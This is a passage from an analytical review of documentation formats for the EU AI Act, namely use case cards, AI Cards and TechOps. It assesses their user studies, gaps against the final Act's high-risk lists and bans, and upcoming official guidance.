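Seven of the respondents had technical backgrounds, and the others included a legal expert, a social scientist and a mathematician. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their own knowledge of the AI Act at 3.27 on average and their knowledge of UML at 2.36. They received a short introduction to UML and to the card, then read three finished cards: the scene narrator, a driver monitor and software that watches students during exams. Their average ratings were as follows:

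| Question | Mean |
|---|---|
| How easy are the cards to understand? | 4.09 |
| How detailed is the table? (3 = adequate) | 3.00 |
| How important is the diagram compared with the table? | 3.45 |
| How appropriate is the learning curve? | 3.55 |
| How well does the card fit the context of the Act? | 4.18 |
| Does it provide the information needed to assess the risk level? | 3.82 |

The group was so small that one person changing one answer by one point would account for the gap between the ratings for the learning curve and the diagram. Answers about risk varied between "very little" and "to a great extent", so even these well-informed readers disagreed about the card's main purpose.

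Five of the 11 respondents thought the table lacked a field. Hupont and colleagues reply that most of the suggestions would fit under "open issues", and that future versions could add a more explicit link to the Act or to other EU policies. But "open issues" already has to cover foreseeable misuse and the provider's promises about data, and a catch-all field is hard to search or compare. Three respondents would have removed something, and their comments concerned the product type, the Sustainable Development Goals and the diagram.

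Some respondents could not tell the "AI system" from its "use cases", or were confused by the arrows between use cases. The authors attribute this to inexperience with UML, which they admit is hard to learn. They expect little trouble for providers, because software companies already use UML. They add that the table matters more than the diagram and is clear even to people who do not know UML.

The point about software companies is plausible, but the paper names regulators and society as the card's target readers, and few of them draw UML diagrams. The confusion also matters legally, because a harmless use case can be part of a high-risk system. Every respondent in the table had just read an introduction to UML, and the paper does not break down the ratings by how well respondents knew UML.

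The larger weakness is that respondents only read cards that somebody else had completed. They did not have to decide where a system ends, pick an application area or think of a misuse. They judged whether a card contained enough information to assess risk, but the study did not check whether they could use it to assess the risk correctly. They also did not see the same product described in another format, such as a model card or a plain paragraph. The paper's conclusion that the card has proved useful to "both policy makers and providers" therefore goes too far. A better test would give providers descriptions of real products, let half of them use the card, and compare both groups' classifications with those of specialist lawyers.

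### The example cards under the final Act

Hupont and colleagues took the lists of products and application areas in their cards from the Council's 2022 draft of the Act. Readers can compare these lists with the current text using *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The driver monitor films the driver's face from inside the car to detect drowsiness and distraction. It warns the driver with beeps and dashboard lights, and never takes control of the car. The card classes it as part of a safety component, so the paper concludes that it is high-risk. That is probably right, although the card has no field for the third-party conformity assessment that Article 6(1) also requires.

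Such a field would need careful wording. In a recital to the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council explain that some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, and that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains high-risk AI. So even if the AI in a product is high-risk, the provider could truthfully write that no outside body will check the product.

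High-risk status also has different consequences for cars and toys. Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, so the Act does not directly require an Annex IV file for the driver monitor. Instead, under Article 109, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed vehicle safety rules. Seven of the card's 18 marked product types are now in Section B: machinery, civil aviation, marine equipment, rail systems and three classes of vehicle. The card marks them the same way as toys or medical devices, so a manufacturer could prepare for the wrong rules.

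The exam software's main use case is "detect cheating". It looks for other people in the room, books, phones, and suspicious speech or eye movements, and it checks the student's face and voice for impersonation. Instructors receive the alerts and decide what to do. The paper treats the software as high-risk, although the card's list has no entry for exam monitoring. The nearest entries are admission to education and evaluating learning outcomes. The final Annex III lists detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, which confirms the paper's classification but makes the card's list out of date.

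A provider of exam software might still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) by arguing that the software only prepares a decision by the instructor. The claim would probably fail, because analysing a student's gaze and behaviour for signs of cheating looks like profiling. But the card has no field for the exemptions or for profiling. A provider could complete it without considering either, and would have to record its reasons for claiming an exemption elsewhere.

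Exam monitoring is one of six entries in the final Annex III that are missing from the card's list. The others are

- emotion recognition in general (the card lists it only for police and border authorities);
- sorting people by sensitive characteristics on the basis of biometric data;
- assessing what level of education somebody should receive;
- detecting or identifying people in migration and border control; and
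- influencing elections or voters.

The music recommender shows how the gap on emotions could mislead a provider. It suggests songs based on the listener's personality, mood and playlist history. Because playlists can reveal a person's vulnerabilities and music can influence behaviour, the card states that the system is meant only to make suitable recommendations and never to manipulate the listener. Under the Act, emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Inferring mood from a playlist would probably not count, but inferring it from the listener's face or voice would, and could make the recommender high-risk. A provider using the card's list would probably choose "entertainment and leisure", which is unmarked.

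The smart camera takes a picture only when everyone in front of it is smiling. Hupont and colleagues consider it a simple, low-risk product, but they report that one office misused similar technology by making workers smile at a camera before they could enter the building or print a document. Management said it wanted a positive working environment, while some workers felt their emotions were being manipulated.

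Article 5 of the Act now bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU could not lawfully use a door camera to judge whether staff were happy. A camera that recognised a smile without inferring any feeling from it might escape the ban. The card can record a ban only under "open issues", which does not distinguish banned uses from merely undesirable ones.

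The final definition of remote biometric identification covers identifying people "without their active involvement". Whether this includes the scene narrator is debatable, because the friends it identifies agreed to register their faces.

New lists would correct the application areas and separate the two groups of products. The outside check, the exemptions, profiling and the bans would need their own fields, and each new field would make a short form longer.

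### AI Cards

Even an up-to-date use case card would contain little about how a provider manages risk. *AI Cards*, which Hupont wrote with Golpayegani and colleagues, addresses this with a summary sheet for one use of an AI system, divided into nine sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| General information | Version, type of product, AI techniques, provider and developer |
| Intended use | Field, purpose, what the AI does, deployer, people subject to its output |
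| Key components | Models, datasets and other parts, with links to their documentation |
| Data processing | Kinds of data, and whether a data protection impact assessment exists |
| Human involvement | Whether users and the people affected know about the system, and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output |
| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, with the types of safeguard |
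| Quality | A chart of qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Pre-determined changes | Planned changes, their frequency and their possible effects |
| Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct that the system follows |

The same information also exists in a form that software can read. This version uses an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines each term and how it relates to the others, so a program can identify, for example, which safeguard addresses which risk. An authority could search a file for measures against discrimination, and a provider could replace a safeguard that had become ineffective without rewriting the whole document. Software could also apply rules to suggest a system's risk level.

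Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate the format on Proctify, an illustrative exam monitor partly inspired by the use case card for student proctoring. The paper on use case cards mentions non-discriminatory access and data governance as issues that the provider of such a system must document. The work on Proctify describes far more specific risks. The software may be less accurate for students with darker skin, raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses, and produce both more false alarms and more missed detections for students whose health or disability affects their facial movements. Instructors may also trust its alerts too readily. Safeguards include more varied training data, frequent accuracy tests, trained human proctors and a clear procedure for responding to an alarm.

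This is closer to what a risk management file has to contain. But the visible sheet only summarises the risks, and the details would have to go into the machine-readable version. The format also leaves out organisational processes and the full documentation of data and models, so it cannot replace the technical file either. The team drew on two international standards for the content of its risk documentation while waiting for harmonised ones, but acknowledges that neither meets the Act's requirements. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty and does not mention harm to individuals.

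The evidence on the format's usability is similar to that for the use case card. After a presentation, 23 master's students at Dublin City University completed a survey. Nearly a third of them held notable positions in public bodies, companies or other organisations. The format scored 66.30 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability scale. The students tended to find it easy to use (3.96 out of 5) but also to think people would need technical support (3.35). All saw some value in it for communicating with authorities, but four saw none for communicating with the public. The survey measured how usable the format seemed and did not test whether a provider could complete one correctly. In 2024 the team was running a further study with AI practitioners, auditors, standards experts and policymakers.

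### TechOps

Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, call use case cards and AI Cards valuable but too general. They argue that neither has enough detail to follow a system from design to monitoring after sale. In their view, existing templates fall short of what the law requires on matters such as software versions, methods of deployment, interactions with other systems and human oversight.

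The criticism is correct for the use case card, which has no place for the provider's name or the version of the system, both of which Annex IV requires. But Hupont and colleagues had already stated largely the same limit, and a provider that has used the card to classify its system may still need something like TechOps.

The TechOps team, which includes people from Volkswagen, Capgemini and Zalando, offers separate templates for data, models and applications. The application template refers to the other two, so each team can document its own work without copying. Every version stays on record unchanged, so an auditor can reconstruct the system's state at an earlier date. One example documents a system that uses video and sensors on building sites to spot workers who lack protective equipment or enter danger zones. Another describes a dataset of skin tones and includes a notice to users that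 most of the people in it have light skin.

The TechOps application template also asks for the purpose, target users, setting, prohibited uses and risk class. It covers much of the same information as the use case card, so a company that adopted TechOps might see little reason to fill in both.

The researchers interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry, and revised the templates in response. Several interviewees complained that the separate templates repeated information, or would overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. Many without a legal background did not know what the Act requires them to document. A short card may be a better starting point for them than three long templates, although the interviews did not test this. One researcher pointed out that developers find it hard to predict inappropriate uses. Providers would have the same difficulty with the use case card, because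 they have to think of foreseeable misuse themselves, with little guidance.

Lucaj and colleagues concede that such thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to maintain. Some interviewees found TechOps easier to follow than datasheets, but the paper reports no trial against use case cards. It also doesn't report that a notified body or an authority examined the completed templates and found them sufficient. TechOps looks more complete than use case cards, but it is still unknown whether it would get a product through an assessment.

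### Official guidance and evidence of use

Providers can expect more official material besides AESIA's guide and the templates that ETSI is developing. The European Parliament and Council have required the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help makers of regulated products comply with the high-risk rules, and guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The AI Office must prepare a questionnaire for deployers who have to assess effects on fundamental rights. The regulation sets no deadline for the simplified documentation form for smaller firms, which is likely to matter most to companies without a legal department.

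Official guidance on classification comes closest to the use case card's purpose. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of uses that are and are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover the product route, which they describe as meant only for AI that affects the safety of regulated products. However, they date from May, before the July amendments to the definition of a safety component.

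An official example that closely matches a provider's product would be better evidence of the product's status than a card the provider has filled in itself. To make the comparison, though, the provider must know exactly what its product does, for whom and with which functions, and the card can help with that. The scene narrator's developer, for instance, would know from the card to look up face recognition as well as aids for blind people.

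Golpayegani and colleagues regard adoption by the AI community as a key test of a documentation format. Proctify draws on the use case card's exam example, and Lucaj and colleagues cite the card among the works behind their model template. Neither paper reports that a company has completed a card for a product on sale, or that an authority has relied on one. The high-risk duties are still at least a year away, so providers have so far had little legal reason to complete a card.
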